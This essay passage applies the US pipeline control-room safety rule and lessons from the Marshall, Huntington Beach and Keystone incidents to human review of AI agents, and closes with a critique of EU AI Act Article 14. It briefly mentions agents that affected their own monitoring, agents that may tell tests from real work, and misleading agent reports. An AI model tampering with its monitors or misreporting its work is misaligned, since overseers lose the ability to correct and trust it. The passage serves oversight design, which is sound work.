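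Some responses have succeeded, such as the one to the Keystone Pipeline rupture beside a North Dakota pump station on 8 April 2025. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) describes how an employee at the station heard a bang and saw oil spraying across a field. Staff shut down the station and called the control room in Calgary, where the leak detection system had also identified a loss of flow. The control room began a full shutdown within about two minutes of the rupture, and valves had isolated the broken section within eight. About 3,500 barrels escaped. But the Marshall control room was just as quick once the gas company called, and that was before companies had to comply with the rule. In both cases somebody had seen the oil, which probably explains the speed better than regulation does.

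The rule is therefore a list of sensible duties with no demonstrated effect. Each duty needs its own justification before reviewers of AI agents adopt it.

### Stop when doubt remains

The control room rule requires companies to define what a controller does about an abnormal condition, but it does not require a shutdown. Companies' own procedures, such as Enbridge's ten-minute limit, require staff to stop the pipeline if they cannot rule out a leak.

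This instruction carries over to reviewing AI agents, and it is often cheaper to follow. If pausing an agent costs $20 in lost time and a serious error would cost $10,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a serious error is above 0.2 percent, the same threshold as before. A reviewer with a real doubt about an action would rarely put the chance below that.

An agent may have no safe state to stop in. If it stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. Pipelines have a milder version of this problem. Closing a valve quickly can cause a pressure surge, so companies plan the order of a shutdown in advance. An agent can work on a copy, or in small steps that software can undo, so it always has a recent safe state to return to. Nobody can undo a sent email or, in many cases, a payment, so a check on those actions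 has to come before they run.

Restarting needs a condition too. Staff at Marshall, at Huntington Beach and at OpenAI in July 2026 all stopped something and restarted it before they understood the problem. A reasonable condition for restarting an agent is that the reviewer has confirmed the cause from evidence the agent did not supply.

### Compare the agent's report with the real system

A pipeline company must do a "point-to-point verification" whenever it adds or moves field equipment, or makes other changes to equipment or displays that affect safety. Someone confirms that the valve on the screen is the right valve in the field, and that the pressure on the display matches the gauge. Under PHMSA's guidance, staff must check every changed point instead of a sample, and should operate the real device where practical, using simulated signals sparingly. They should do same-day checks of any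 readings that controllers already rely on.

This duty transfers better than any other in the rule. When an agent reports that it fixed a fault, ran the tests and deleted only temporary files, its report corresponds to the display, and the files and test results correspond to the field equipment. A reviewer can rerun the tests on a clean copy and compare the agent's account with a list of the files that changed. Ordinary software can do most of this in seconds, so a company could follow PHMSA's ban on sampling and check every change, even with hundreds a day.

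PHMSA also requires the check when only the display has changed. The need for this check is easy to overlook with agents, because a new summary format looks harmless but may leave out something reviewers relied on.

The comparison detects only differences between the agent's report and what actually happened. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's records and accurately reports doing so will pass, so someone still has to judge whether the action was right.

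### Handovers, changes and lessons

PHMSA expects controllers to do a handover even after an uneventful shift, because the next controller needs to know that nothing unusual happened. It expects one even if the same person will be back in the morning, since that person might fall ill or forget something.

Reviewers of AI agents should keep this duty and extend it to the agents. An agent's work often passes to a second agent, or to a new session that has only a summary. If the summary lists progress but leaves out doubts, whoever takes over is as badly placed as operator B1 was at Marshall. A good handover lists unresolved doubts, disabled checks, and exceptions still in force. Nobody taking over will have time to read a complete automatic log, so it can't replace the handover.

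Pipeline companies must also consult control room staff when they plan changes to equipment, and field staff must call the control room about changes that affect it. At Marshall, nobody had set up the leak detection software for the closed valves at Niles. People who review an agent need similar warning when its model, tools or permissions change, because they learn what mistakes the agent tends to make, and a new model may make different ones.

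The duty to learn from accidents should carry over in a stronger form. The pipeline rule requires companies to review reportable accidents to see whether control room actions contributed. PHMSA had first proposed including certain other events, according to the Federal Register notice. Reportable accidents are rare at any one company, so it may learn little from these reviews. Agents make mistakes much more often, and the ones reviewers catch are also worth studying because they show which signs helped reviewers spot the error.

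The NTSB wants pipeline companies to go beyond the minimum rules and adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide processes for finding and reducing risks. It says such a system would have helped at both Marshall and Huntington Beach. That is plausible, but the NTSB also cites the 2018 gas explosions in Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, where the company had been introducing such a system since 2015. A company could spend years building a similar process for AI and still miss a serious error.

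### Alarms and workload need shorter intervals

The monthly review of false and disabled alarms and the yearly check on workload are worth copying, but the intervals were set for pipelines and can be too long for AI agents. An agent might make 200 changes a day, four of them seriously wrong. If somebody disables its monitor just after a monthly review, the agent will make about 6,000 changes, including 120 serious errors, before the next one. The company therefore needs an immediate alert when a monitor is disabled. Less urgent questions, such as which flags keep proving false, can wait for the monthly review.

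A year is also too long to wait for a workload check. At two minutes each, 200 changes take a reviewer 400 minutes, most of a working day. If the agent's output doubles in March and the next check is in December, the reviewer will spend nine months giving each change one minute. It would be safer to make the agent wait whenever the review queue reaches a fixed length, much as a controller can slow the pumps.

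### Practise on planted errors

Pipeline controllers must train on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise to recognize abnormal conditions. The equivalent for AI review is to plant known errors in the reviewers' ordinary queue and have software block any they approve from reaching the product. This is better than most pipeline training, because reviewers practise during normal work and the company learns what share of the planted errors they catch.

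A company needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent, but planting 100 errors at two a day would take ten working weeks. The measured rate will probably be too high, since people miss more targets when targets are rarer, and planting errors makes them less rare. The company should also record how often reviewers reject sound work, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

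The rule requires training to cover abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence. At Huntington Beach, abnormal operating conditions contributed to the controllers' decision that the leak alarms were false, according to the NTSB's *Board Meeting Summary*. A planted error should therefore sometimes come with a harmless oddity that seems to explain it. For example, a change might fail one test because the test is out of date, and another because the change is wrong.

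Since January 2018, more than seven years after Marshall, companies have also had to train controllers together with the people they work with. This rule carries over to decisions that involve several people, such as a reviewer, a security engineer and the owner of the system an agent is changing. It doesn't apply to a programmer working alone, and the direct evidence for team training is limited. If a company runs only one exercise, it should have a junior reviewer challenge a senior colleague who offers a harmless explanation for a problem, because that is what the staff at Marshall most needed to practise.

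### Decide who may overrule a reviewer

Pipeline companies must define the roles and qualifications of anyone who can direct or overrule a controller's technical actions. PHMSA adds in its guidance that whoever uses this authority is then in control of the pipeline and responsible for what happens. Procedures should cover cases where the controller disagrees. A company can decide that nobody has this authority, but it should put that in writing.

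AI review should adopt, almost unchanged, the rule on who may direct or overrule a controller. The analyst at Marshall and, allegedly, the superintendent at Huntington Beach steered controllers' decisions without the authority to do so. The equivalent in a software company might be a product manager who wants a rejected change released today. If the manager can approve the change, the manager is now the reviewer and should have to read it and sign for the decision. It also makes sense to let anyone stop an agent but only a few named people restart it.

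PHMSA originally wanted a senior executive to certify each year that controllers' training was adequate and that the company had complied with the rule. Trade associations objected, and the Federal Register notice explains that PHMSA dropped the idea, partly because lower-level staff would do the checking. For AI review, an executive's signature would matter less than test results. Executives who rely on human review should see what share of planted errors it catches, so that they don't overestimate it as Enbridge's managers overestimated the ten-minute limit.

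### Where agents differ from pipelines

The strongest reason to doubt these comparisons is that a pipeline obeys conservation of mass, so missing oil leaves a measurable gap, whereas a bad summary or a poor design decision may not. Software sometimes allows a similar test. In a program that moves money between accounts, the total should be the same before and after each transfer, apart from fees. A formal proof goes further, using computer-checked logic to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. But a transfer to the wrong account leaves the total unchanged, and a proof is only as useful as the property somebody chose to prove. Even in a pipeline, staff may not respond correctly to a measurable gap. At Marshall, they restarted the pumps despite having 185,000 gallons they could not account for.

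Agents also work much faster. The Keystone shutdown was about as quick as a human response gets, yet an agent running one command a second could have run about 100 commands before the shutdown began. Even a quick reviewer would be too slow, so the company has to hold risky actions until a person or a program has checked them, and use automatic limits for the clear cases, as some pipelines do.

Pipeline controllers and people reviewing AI agents should both look at the evidence before they consider an explanation. Unlike a pressure gauge, an agent can give a fluent explanation for a mistake, but controllers also hear explanations from people, as they did from the analyst at Marshall.

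The pipeline rule does not require a company to keep records that an agent cannot alter, so it is weakest where the agent can affect its own monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did. A company has to add that requirement and protect the records with credentials the agent cannot access. It can test the monitor by planting harmful actions, but this may not work if the agent can tell a test from real work.

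### How to spend 400 minutes of review

The illustrative agent's 200 daily changes take 400 minutes to review at two minutes each. Suppose that at this speed the reviewer catches 30 percent of serious errors, or 1.2 of the day's four. The reviewer could instead spend the same 400 minutes on the 40 riskiest changes, at ten minutes each, and catch 80 percent of the errors among them. The result depends on how many of the errors the risk ranking puts in those 40:

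| Plan | Errors among the changes reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 changes, 2 minutes each | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 riskiest, good ranking | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 riskiest, break-even ranking | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 chosen at random | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.36 |

The break-even point is where 80 percent of the captured errors equals 30 percent of all errors:

0.8 × share captured = 0.3, so share captured = 0.375

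The second plan therefore catches more of the serious errors only if the 40 top-ranked changes contain more than 37.5 percent of them. A random 40 would contain only 20 percent on average, so a company without a good way to rank changes would do better to skim all 200.

A company can't easily learn how good its ranking is from ordinary work. With the good ranking, one error a day remains among the 160 changes nobody reads. If the reviewer spent another 40 minutes a day reading four of those, chosen at random, they would find an error about once every 50 days. A much quicker test is to put 100 known errors through the ranking and count how many land in the top fifth. These should include errors the agent itself failed to recognize, because a ranking made by a similar AI model may rate those as safe.

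Even with the good ranking, 1.6 serious errors get through each day. If that is too many, the company needs better automatic tests, more reviewers or fewer changes.

### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the second always defers to the first, the pair misses 30 percent, the same as the first reviewer alone. If the second defers on half the changes and judges the rest independently, the pair misses 19.5 percent.

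A second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound changes, and either can block a change, two independent reviewers together block 19 percent of them. The company has to decide whether catching more bad changes is worth the added delay.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict keeps the second from simply deferring to it, but both may still miss the same errors. They may find the same errors hard to spot, or rely on the same faulty test, as the two analysts at Marshall relied on the same software. Giving them different methods helps, such as having one read the code while the other runs it on difficult inputs. Planting known errors shows how much the second check adds. If each reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted errors, the second catches about 21 of the errors the first missed when their misses overlap on nine, but only five when they overlap on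 25.

### What Article 14 leaves unmeasured

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

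Article 14 requires companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

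Much of this resembles the control room rule, and the requirement for a safe state is more explicit than anything in it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, limit how many outputs one person reviews, or require testing reviewers with known errors. The reviewer who skims 200 changes and misses 70 percent of the serious errors could still be competent, trained and authorized to press the stop button. No one has to declare the reviewer's accuracy, although Article 15 requires developers to declare the AI system's.

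Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan were trained in AI and still did much worse when the advice contained errors, so awareness is a weak safeguard.

The Act sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The checks should be separate, because a second person who merely agrees with the first adds nothing. But if both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match, they may well make the same mistake, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often this happens.
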